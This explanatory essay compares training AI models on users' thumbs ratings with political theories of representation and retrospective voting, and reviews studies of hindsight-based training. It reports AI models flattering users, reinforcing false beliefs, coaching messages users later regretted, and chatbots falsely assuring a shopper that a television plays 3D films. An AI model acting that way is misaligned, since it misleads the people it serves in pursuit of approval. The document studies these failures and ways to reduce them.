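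Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment than to the average conversation. This held for false beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

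The pattern changed when users had apparently acted. In the December conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 cases in which people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their intuition. In the sample with ratings, conversations with signs that a user had acted against her values, or had adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers, received substantially fewer thumbs-up than average.

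These people resemble the woman writing to her brother. She might give Draft A a thumbs-up in the evening, then return to the conversation the next day, after he has replied, and give it a thumbs-down. The later rating is a hindsight rating, but the developer may not be able to tell it from any other thumbs-down.

Users who had come to believe something false were an exception. They still rated their conversations above average, even when they seemed to have acted on the belief. In the December sample, some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them, and most still expressed belief rather than regret. Seeing the consequences does not lead users to correct their ratings if they explain those consequences with the same false belief. This problem grows when the AI has changed the user who is rating it.

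Part of the reversal comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions. They relied largely on expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who sent Claude's message and was glad of it would not count, nor would someone who regretted it but never returned to the conversation. The reversal is therefore evidence that early approval can turn into regret, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

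The high ratings users gave beforehand also have more than one possible explanation. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a useful part of it and ignored the rest. Nobody knows how that user would have rated a different answer to the same request. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical, since they tend to react to unusually good or bad answers. Sharma and colleagues also mention that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case their approval would not be a passing mood. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues avoid some of these problems because participants did not choose the kind of answer they got.

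### From thumbs ratings to a reward model

If users rate disempowering conversations highly, a reward model trained only on their ratings would probably favour such conversations too. Anthropic trains its reward models on more than thumbs ratings, and Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. In these, a user might ask the assistant to confirm a suspicion or tell her what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then drew some of the answers at random and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers gives the scores more influence over the result, so varying the number imitates training at different strengths without changing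 the assistant.

If the reward model had scored disempowering answers consistently higher, their share should have grown as it chose from more answers. The share changed little. A reward model can therefore avoid the full bias in users' thumbs ratings, so the outcome in the business-plan example is avoidable. But the reward model did not steer the assistant away from disempowering answers either, and it sometimes chose one when a better answer was available. The conversations were artificial, and the model that judged the answers sometimes classified similar ones differently, so the real effect may be smaller or larger than the test could detect.

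### Two selves

Economists and computer scientists had met a similar problem with social media, where companies watch what people click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user as having an impulsive self that responds to whatever is in front of it and a second self that considers whether the time is well spent. They imagine a platform that is run in good faith to serve the second self's view of what is best for the user, but can only observe her engagement.

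A simplified version shows why this is difficult. Suppose a woman opens an app to read one post, which is worth 3 points more to her considering self than the time it takes. Each further post is worth 1 point less than the time it takes. Her considering self would stop after the first, but each time she finishes a post, there is some chance that her impulsive self carries on to another.

If that chance is 50 per cent, she reads two posts on average and comes out 2 points ahead. If the platform makes its posts more tempting and the chance rises to 80 per cent, she reads five on average and loses 1 point. Her engagement has more than doubled, but she is worse off. She might then delete the app, although she would have kept a less tempting version.

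Engagement can also rise because the posts have improved. If each further post were worth more than the time it took, both selves would want to continue, and she would read more and be better off. The platform cannot tell from the number of posts she reads alone whether it has made the posts more useful or just harder to resist.

The model applies most directly to the usage figures in OpenAI's A/B test and to the finding that people were more willing to return to an AI model that took their side. It applies less directly to a thumbs rating, because the user has to stop and judge the answer, which gives her considering self some influence. But she may rate the answer within seconds, while she is still angry. In that case, under the model, letting her calm down first would probably help.

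Impulse does not fully explain these ratings. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues answered a questionnaire about the quality of what they had read, and many who preferred the endorsing answers considered them objective. People who have heard only one side can still reach the wrong conclusion after reflection. More time may not help the man with the business plan unless he also learns that his forecast is unrealistic.

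Using this model also means assuming that the wishes that should count are the ones a person has on reflection. That seems right when someone regrets an evening spent scrolling, but it is less obvious when a woman furious with her brother wants sympathy before she does anything sensible, since the sympathy may be worth having too.

### What on-the-spot ratings are good for

A defender of momentary approval can point out that people can immediately check much of what they ask an assistant for. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works, and someone who wants her letter shortened knows what it was meant to say. In the December sample, about 40 per cent of conversations concerned software, where the risk of disempowerment was lowest, and less than 8 per cent concerned relationships and lifestyle, where it was highest.

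This argument largely holds up against the evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested advice about conflicts between people, and their results do not suggest that users would prefer a formula that flatters them but returns the wrong total. A quick check has limits even here, since a program can run correctly on the first try and still contain a security flaw. But waiting a month to rate every formula would add a long delay and improve few ratings.

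Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said thumbs ratings were often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is plausible when the assistant has ignored an instruction, invented a reference or answered in the wrong language. The company published no figures to support it, and personal advice is a likely exception. Someone who asks about his business plan may press thumbs-down on a candid answer because it disappointed him. A reward signal that subtracts a fixed amount for every thumbs-down penalizes that answer as much as a real fault, though a developer who reads the conversation can tell the difference.

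The strongest argument for momentary approval is that it comes from users themselves. When Burke appealed to the opinion his voters would have in five years, he was relying on his own prediction of it. A developer that relies on estimates of users' interests can likewise keep believing that its product is good for people who dislike it. Those people's ratings directly contradict that belief, and the developer cannot easily dismiss them as its own prediction. A developer that stopped collecting ratings because users are sometimes wrong would lose one of the few ways users can tell it about its own mistakes.

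This protects users if a developer misreports their opinions, but protects them less if the developer's assistant influences those opinions. The participants who rated endorsing answers higher were giving their sincere opinion, and the users who had adopted false beliefs presumably were too. So although a thumbs-up on a personal question is good evidence that the user liked the answer, it is poor evidence that the answer served her interests.

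Developers can act on that difference by keeping the user's rating and adding a separate measure of benefit. In the business-plan example, the candid answer scores higher when benefit carries more than 57 per cent of the weight. An automatic test may be enough to measure the benefit of a spreadsheet formula. For a message to a brother, the developer has to wait and see what happens, ask the user to reconsider, or judge on her behalf.

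## Retrospective voting: judging representatives by results

Voters have long been able to keep or remove an incumbent according to past results rather than promises, a practice called retrospective voting. A voter who does this only has to notice, some years later, whether things have gone well, without having to predict what a tax or a trade treaty will do.

The trustee argument needs a sanction that restrains bad representatives without deterring good ones. Voting on results might provide it, because a representative who defied his constituents and turned out to be right would keep his seat. This can work only if voters learn the results of his decisions before they vote and judge them sensibly.

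### Rewarding results without understanding policy

The political scientist V. O. Key defended this way of voting in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), at a time when surveys kept finding that most Americans knew little about policy. He used polls on presidential elections from 1936 to 1960 to compare people who stayed with one party in consecutive elections with people who switched. The switchers tended to move towards the party they agreed with on current issues. Key concluded that voters behave fairly sensibly, largely by rewarding or punishing a government for what it has done.

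Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) emphasised how little a voter needs to know to judge a government by its results. She may be unable to describe its economic policy, but she knows whether she kept her job and what her shopping costs. Fiorina thought that party loyalty was partly a running tally of such experiences. A woman of fifty who calls herself a Democrat may be summing up thirty years of experience under both parties, so one bad year under a Democratic president won't necessarily change her vote.

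John Ferejohn turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1986. In his model, voters see only how well off they are, not how hard an incumbent works or how difficult his circumstances are. They therefore set a standard for their own well-being and re-elect him if he meets it.

Choosing the standard is difficult because it motivates the incumbent only when his effort could determine whether he meets it. Suppose voters demand economic growth of 3 per cent. He has no reason to make an effort if the world economy is booming and growth will reach 3 per cent whatever he does, or if there is a slump and his best effort would produce only 1 per cent.

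Ferejohn's voters use elections to discipline politicians, but voters can also use them to select better ones. In a model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2019), voters look at an official's record to work out what he wants, and vote on that basis.

The two purposes can require different votes. Suppose a governor blames his state's poor economy on a national recession. Voters who want to discipline officials have a reason to ignore the excuse, since every governor with a bad record would offer one, but those who want the best person for the next term should consider whether it is true.

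### Serving the voters of the next election

Retrospective voting gives representatives a reason to care what constituents will think later. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge called the result anticipatory representation, in which a representative tries to please voters at the next election, whose views may have changed since they last voted.

Suppose a mayor can replace the city's water pipes in her first year. Residents will hate the roadworks, but the roads will be clear and the water cleaner by the time they vote. If she wants to stay in office and can forecast this reasonably well, she should go ahead, even if she feels none of the duty Burke invoked when he appealed to his voters' later opinion.

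Madison's worry about policies that take years to work still applies, since a successor would get the credit for pipes that took six years to lay. The mayor can also improve her chances by changing what residents think before they vote. Mansbridge pointed out that a representative might do this by explaining her decisions honestly or by manipulating people.

### When the popular choice is safer

An incumbent may also doubt that voters will know the results by election day. He then has a reason to pander, which means choosing the popular option while believing that another would serve people better.

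Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts published the standard model of this in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). In their model, an executive has private information about which policy is better, and more competent executives have better information. Voters want to keep a competent executive but might not learn the consequences of his choice before they vote.

A simplified case shows where the pressure comes from. An incumbent must choose between policies A and B, and voters think there is a 60 per cent chance that A is better. The incumbent starts from the same estimate but also has advice from experts, who are right 80 per cent of the time, whichever policy is better. The experts recommend B.

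To work out how likely they are to be right, he compares two possibilities. The chance that B is better and the experts recommend it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance that A is better and they recommend B by mistake is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that B is better, given their advice, is therefore

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 8/11, or about 73 per cent.

An incumbent who cared only about his constituents would choose B. Now suppose he cares only about re-election and voters follow a fixed rule. If they learn before the election which policy was better, they keep him if he chose it and remove him if he didn't. If they don't learn, they keep him if he chose A. The rule is assumed here, whereas Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts derive voters' behaviour from what voters know and want.

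Let q be the chance that voters learn which policy was better. His chances of re-election are

if he chooses B: q × 8/11

if he chooses A: q × 3/11 + (1 − q)

Choosing B is at least as good for him when 16q/11 is at least 1, that is, when q is at least 11/16, or about 69 per cent.

| Chance that voters learn the outcome | Chance of re-election with A | Chance of re-election with B |
|---|---|---|
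| 25% | 82% | 18% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |
| 69% (11/16) | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% |

When voters have an even chance of learning the outcome, the incumbent does far better by choosing A, even though he believes B is much more likely to be the better policy. Over many such decisions, an incumbent who followed the experts would be right 80 per cent of the time. One who always chose A would be acting as a delegate rather than a trustee, and would be right 60 per cent of the time, which is no better than voters would do by deciding for themselves.

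Better advice doesn't solve the problem. If p is the probability, given the advice, that B is better, and q is the probability that voters learn the outcome, the incumbent chooses B only when q is at least 1/(2p). Even if he were certain that B was better, he would choose A whenever q was below 50 per cent.

The voters in this example have some reason to keep an incumbent who chose A. If every incumbent followed expert advice, those who chose A would be right 86 per cent of the time and those who chose B only 73 per cent, because voters' initial view is some evidence in favour of A. A 2011 article from Stanford's business school describes this as an "asymmetric burden of proof". Only the incumbent who makes the unpopular choice needs the result to be known to stay in office.

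The example harshly assumes that the incumbent cares only about his job. In his lectures *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, Maskin (2010) points out that officials may also want to leave a legacy, though he thinks this may not always be enough. Suppose the incumbent cares 60 per cent as much about getting the policy right as about re-election. He then follows the advice whenever q is at least 50 per cent, rather than 69 per cent.

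Voters can also help by checking the results of unpopular decisions more often. Suppose they learn the outcome half the time when the incumbent chooses A, but 90 per cent of the time when he chooses B, the unpopular option. His chance of re-election is then 64 per cent with A and 65 per cent with B, so even an incumbent who cares only about keeping his job slightly prefers B.

How close the election is also matters. In the full model, an incumbent who is far ahead of his challenger can make an unpopular choice and still win, and one who is far behind may gain nothing from a popular one. Later research by Canes-Wrone and Shotts on actual presidents fits this. As Newswise reported in 2004, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions.

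However, an unpopular decision does not prove that a politician has integrity. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found conditions under which an executive gains by choosing a policy that is unpopular and that his own information suggests is bad for voters. An incumbent who is likely to lose may gamble on such a policy to look bold.

### Officials who cannot lose their jobs

If elections cause pandering, one answer is to let some officials decide without facing them. Maskin and Tirole's earlier paper, *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), compares decisions made directly by the public, by officials who must seek re-election ("politicians"), and by officials who need not ("judges"). Elections let the public discipline officials and remove bad ones, but may also lead officials to pander and to give too little weight to the welfare of minorities.

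In the example above, suppose q is low, so that anyone who needs votes chooses A, and suppose some officials want the opposite of what is good for voters. All politicians then choose A, which is the better policy for voters 60 per cent of the time. Judges who share the voters' aims choose the better policy 80 per cent of the time, but judges with the opposite aims do the reverse of what the experts advise and choose it only 20 per cent of the time. Voters therefore do better with judges only if more than two thirds of officials share the voters' aims.

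The result depends on a very pessimistic assumption about the other third. But it explains why pandering alone doesn't justify independence, since the pressure that makes a well-meaning official ignore good advice also stops a hostile one from doing as much harm as he could.

The harm to minorities does not depend on voters' ignorance. If policy A benefits 70 per cent of voters a little and ruins the other 30 per cent, a politician can win by choosing it even when everybody knows exactly what it does. Waiting for the results would not protect the minority, because the majority would be satisfied with them.

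### Giving the last months too much weight

In these models, voters who learn the outcome judge it correctly. Real voters can give recent results too much weight, hold the incumbent responsible for things he did not cause, or overlook harm that he prevented. Researchers have studied all of these faults, mostly in the United States, and some of the evidence is much better than the rest.

American presidential election results follow the economy in the election year far more closely than the economy over the whole term. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, wrote in an article for YouGov that voters respond mainly to growth in the six months before the election. He thinks that instead of asking Ronald Reagan's question, whether they are better off than four years ago, voters ask whether they are better off than six months ago.

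Suppose incomes grow by 4, 4, 2 and 0 per cent in successive years under one president, or about 10 per cent in all, and by 0, 0, 1 and 4 per cent under another, or about 5 per cent in all. Voters who look only at the final year will remove the first president and keep the second, although incomes grew about twice as much under the first. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, compares this way of choosing presidents to tossing a coin.

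In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) used surveys and experiments to test whether voters give the election year extra weight unintentionally, rather than because they care more about the recent past or regard it as a better guide to the next term. They found that people intend to judge presidents on growth over the whole term, but that figure isn't readily available, so they unintentionally use the election year's growth instead. When people were given the cumulative figure, they stopped giving the election year extra weight.

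Psychologists have found the same habit outside politics. In a well-known example that Lenz cites, patients who had undergone a colonoscopy judged how painful it had been mostly by the worst moment and the end, rather than by the whole experience. If voters emphasize the election year because they use a similar shortcut, there is a simple remedy. Healy (2014) proposes that governments and news media report total income growth over a president's term alongside the yearly figure.

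The remedy assumes that people will use the better figure when they have it. *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, by Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), gives a reason for caution. They removed most of the complications of politics by having participants play a game for money. A computerised "allocator" paid each participant over a series of periods, and the participant then decided whether to keep that allocator or exchange it for another. Participants knew that all periods counted equally and could earn more by weighting them equally.

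Even so, they gave too much weight to recent payments when they knew the decision was approaching. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance had a similar effect. So poor economic reporting isn't the only cause of the bias, and an incumbent with a good final year can encourage it.

Some survey evidence from the 2012 presidential election suggests that real voters know little about the economy over any period, and are no more accurate about the recent past than about the longer record. A voter who is wrong about both would not vote much better by weighting them correctly.

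### Blaming the incumbent for bad luck

Huber and colleagues also added a lottery to their game. Participants could see that it had nothing to do with the allocator, but its result still affected whether they kept the allocator. Rewarding or punishing the allocator for their own luck is a different mistake from having a short memory, because a voter who remembers all four years perfectly could still hold a president responsible for the weather.

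In the most famous claim of this kind, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters in New Jersey's beach resorts punished President Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks he could hardly have prevented. The attacks killed four people in July 1916, and the resorts lost much of their summer trade. Achen and Bartels compared the change in Wilson's vote share since the previous election in beach counties with the change in the rest of the state. They estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties, Salon (2022) reported.

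Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, re-examined the claim. They collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic evidence that attacks affect elections. The New Jersey effect became smaller and statistically weaker when they changed how they analysed the data. Achen and Bartels had also found a drop in Wilson's vote in the beach towns of Ocean County, but it shrank considerably once Fowler and Hall corrected errors involving town boundaries, and the other beach counties showed no such drop.

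Fowler and Hall then applied the same method to elections in which there had been no shark attacks. It found an effect quite often there too, which makes the 1916 result less convincing. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* explains that Achen and Bartels had reported a probability of about 1 in 100 of getting so large an estimate by chance, while in Fowler and Hall's comparison it was nearly 1 in 3.

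Achen and Bartels answered each criticism in the *Journal of Politics*, and the blog post *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019) presents both sides. Achen and Bartels objected that they had never claimed that shark attacks influence presidential elections in general. Their argument was about voters who suffer a serious loss and blame the government for it, and most shark attacks don't ruin a region's summer.

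This is a fair answer to the nationwide analysis, but the case for an effect in 1916 then depends on a few counties in a single election. If a fairly ordinary swing in the vote could have produced the same pattern, we can't conclude much from it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article in *American Politics Research*, returns to the link between the attacks, tourism and Wilson's vote.

A similar dispute concerns an earlier study which found that incumbents did better in places where the local college football team had won shortly before the election. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Montagne argue that this finding was probably a false positive, a chance pattern rather than a real effect.

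Even if an incumbent does lose votes after a disaster, voters may be judging his response rather than blaming him for the disaster. They might reasonably remove a governor whose rescue boats arrived two days late in a flood, and a researcher with only the election results could wrongly conclude that they blamed him for the flood.

The laboratory evidence for misplaced blame is therefore stronger than the famous cases from real elections. Economic growth is probably a more important example than sharks or football, because it depends on many things besides the government. Voters who consider growth over the whole term avoid the bias towards the last few months, but they may still reward a president for a boom that began abroad.

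### Overlooking harm that did not happen

Some of a representative's best decisions produce no result that voters would notice. If a city strengthens its flood defences and the next storm does little damage, residents may conclude that the storm was mild. To give the mayor credit, they would have to imagine the flood that the defences prevented.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether voters give credit of this kind. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in some 3,000 American counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. They tested whether the president's party gained votes where either kind of spending had risen, controlling for lasting differences between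 counties, national swings and the party's previous vote in the county.

Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in vote share for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. Spending another $1 per person on preparedness before the 2000 election, about $291 million in all, would have brought a net benefit of roughly $4 billion.

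That last figure is probably too high. It assumes that the next project would prevent as much damage per dollar as past ones, although governments tend to choose the most urgent projects first. The vote estimates also come from observed spending rather than an experiment. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and Healy and Malhotra tried to account for this by controlling for the previous vote. But the gap in value is so large that preparedness would still be worth far more than it costs, even at a much lower return.

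Short memory among voters does not explain these results. When Healy and Malhotra counted only spending in the year before the election, they found effects similar to those for spending over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which they could more easily have credited to the right president.

The form of the spending explained part of the difference. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness payments too.

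Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure", and many researchers came to accept that the public doesn't want to pay for prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that this conclusion confuses what voters want with what they know about. The election data show that preparedness wins no votes, but people can't reward spending they have never heard of.

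They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent said the government should prioritise prevention, while 20 per cent chose relief. Prevention also had majority support among Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government. About 30 per cent of respondents mentioned prevention in their own words before being asked about it, which suggests that they were not just agreeing with the questions.

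Gilens and colleagues tested whether this preference would affect votes by describing a governor seeking re-election who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that the governor who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing spending on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

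People may be more public-spirited in a survey than in a polling booth, and these respondents were volunteers from an online panel, not a random sample. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at state ballots from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 general-election referendums that legislatures had called solely on disaster prevention, compared with 75 per cent of all general-election referendums called by legislatures over a similar period. Eleven referendums is a small sample, and some followed a recent disaster. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that the public cares only about relief after a disaster.

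Both sets of findings can be true. Relief arrives while the disaster is in the news, often as a cheque, whereas a stronger flood wall attracts little attention unless it fails. In the survey, every respondent learned what the governor had done, so prevention and relief were equally visible. This is like raising q in the worked example, where q is the chance that voters learn what they need to know.

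Politicians' own mistakes may make the problem worse. Gilens and colleagues cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to spend on prevention or to publicise what he does spend. Anticipatory representation then fails because he has misjudged what voters will approve of, even though they would have rewarded him for prevention.

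The respondents who favoured prevention also judged the policy itself, which Key and Fiorina's retrospective voters didn't have to do. They learned what the governor had decided, but not how many floods he had prevented, and supported him because they thought the decision was sensible. To judge prevention by its results, they would need an estimate of the damage that would have occurred without it, and a reason to trust whoever made the estimate.

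## Training on hindsight, compared with retrospective voting

Voters could judge flood defences by their results if someone gave them an estimate of the flooding the defences had prevented and they had reason to trust it. The developer of an AI assistant can easily produce estimates of this kind. A language model can simulate what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out, so that a rater can see a simulated outcome before judging the answer. Unlike an electorate, the developer can also rerun the same situation with a different answer.

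### From a conversation to a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They designed it for advice, which helps or harms people mainly through what they do with it.

In one of their examples, a customer wants a television that plays 3D films and would like to pay as little as possible. Set A costs $1,807 and set B costs $1,475, and both play 3D films. Set C costs $953, and its description doesn't mention 3D. The shop's chatbot has the descriptions, while the customer sees only the prices. Training then takes five steps:

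1. The customer asks the chatbot which sets play 3D films, and it answers.
2. She decides to buy A, B, C or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a language model that simulates what happens next, reports whether the set she bought meets her requirement.
4. Knowing this, she says whether she prefers this shop's service or another shop's.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on many such choices, as in ordinary preference-based training.

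Ordinary training leaves out the simulated outcome, so the customer judges the service by what the chatbot has led her to expect. In the example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that all three sets play 3D films, and she bought C. One trained on hindsight ratings told her that C's description didn't mention 3D, and she bought B.

### Why raising hopes stops paying

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what she does next. Let U(s, z) be how well things then turn out for her, on average, if the true state of the world is s. In simplified notation,

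foresight value: F(z) = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value: H(z) = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model, w(s)

Her beliefs depend on z, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making her more hopeful. The world model doesn't receive the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can change w.

Suppose, for simplicity, that C is the only set in the shop. Buying it is worth 1 if it plays 3D films and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The world model gives a 30 per cent chance that it plays them. If the chatbot tells the customer that C plays 3D films, and she becomes 95 per cent sure of it, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know and she buys nothing, both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore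 rewards the false assurance, while training on hindsight penalises it.

The chatbot's words affect the hindsight value only through what the customer does. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot increase the inaccuracies by talking. They are right about inflated hopes, but training can still exploit an error that is present whatever the chatbot says. If the world model wrongly treats every television as able to play 3D films, a chatbot that always recommends the cheapest set will earn excellent ratings.

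The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, though it can shrink slowly when later results matter nearly as much as early ones. Suppose each week is scored from −1 to 1 and counts for 90 per cent as much as the week before. Two answers can then differ by at most 20 points in total. The formula in the proof gives a maximum error in that difference of 6.3 points if the simulation stops after 10 weeks, and 0.1 if it stops after 50.

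### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the world model and the judge. The researchers used it to generate 11,000 comparisons for each setting, then trained two much smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on those comparisons.

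They scored the true utility of each decision separately from anyone's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the stated requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The customer who needed 3D would score 1 for buying set B and 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82, for buying set A.

With Llama 2 in the shopping setting, ordinary training raised the simulated customers' average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight gave lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher true utility, 0.18. When the small assistant model served as its own world model, true utility was 0.12, so a fairly crude simulation gave most of the benefit.

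They then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Regret in the table is the share who returned it.

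| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differ. A developer who ran an A/B test of immediate ratings, as OpenAI did before releasing its GPT-4o update, would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, although buyers who used one were nearly three times as likely to regret their purchase. Immediate ratings also correlated positively with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but had no significant relation to it for the other. Momentary approval may be better evidence when the assistant has not been trained to seek it.

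This was a favourable test for hindsight. Nobody spent their own money or took a television home, and a typical participant finished in about five minutes. The researchers assigned each person a single requirement and used a hidden table to determine whether the product met it, so the hindsight rating was close to a check on whether the chatbot had told the truth. People who ask for advice about a job or a marriage have several aims at once, and no such table exists to show whether the advice served them.

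The feedback used in training also came from a language model rather than people. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 shopping scenarios. The model's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all 10, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a model that matched the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of matching it in all 10.

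Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. One test measures a form of sycophancy, how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. Training with hindsight on shopping lowered the score from 0.685 to 0.667, while ordinary training raised it to 0.700. The drop is small, so these results don't show that training an assistant to be honest about products would also make it candid about a user's personal conflicts.

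Training on hindsight can fail when the customer learns too little afterwards. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. It had been trained with what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, in which the simulated customer learns only about the product she bought. Her dishwasher had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns about every option and could notice that she had overspent by $180.

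### Asking real users again later

Developers can also ask people to rate an answer after they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation with an assistant such as ChatGPT, then asks again when they open an email that appears to be about the same matter. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

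Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change, and only barely so (p = 0.045). With eight participants and several qualities tested, this is only weak evidence that early ratings are too generous. Most of the conversations were about homework, and very few were about relationships.

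The reasons people gave are more informative. One woman relied on ChatGPT when she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them told her that it no longer applied. Her lower rating is a hindsight rating because she had acted on the answer and seen the result. Another participant read several papers, thought for longer and decided that the answer was more accurate than he had first believed, which is closer to reflective endorsement. A developer who sees only the two ratings and their dates can't tell these cases apart. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they cannot say whether the later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was.

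*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of personal advice, a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later reported following its advice. The advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, and 60 per cent of people followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high.

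Someone in that trial who followed the advice and felt no better could not have known whether she would have felt worse without it. Researchers can estimate the difference by comparing randomly assigned groups. For advice of this kind, a developer may therefore learn more by giving two versions of an assistant to different groups and measuring how people are doing two weeks later than by asking each user whether the advice helped.

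Mood during a conversation is a poor substitute for that later measurement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which AI models that sought a relationship with the user made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than models that avoided one. The difference shrank over repeated sessions, and people's psychological and social health did not improve.

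Surveys tend to lose more participants the longer they wait to follow up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63 per cent, but they did not assign anyone to use the service, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain part of the link.

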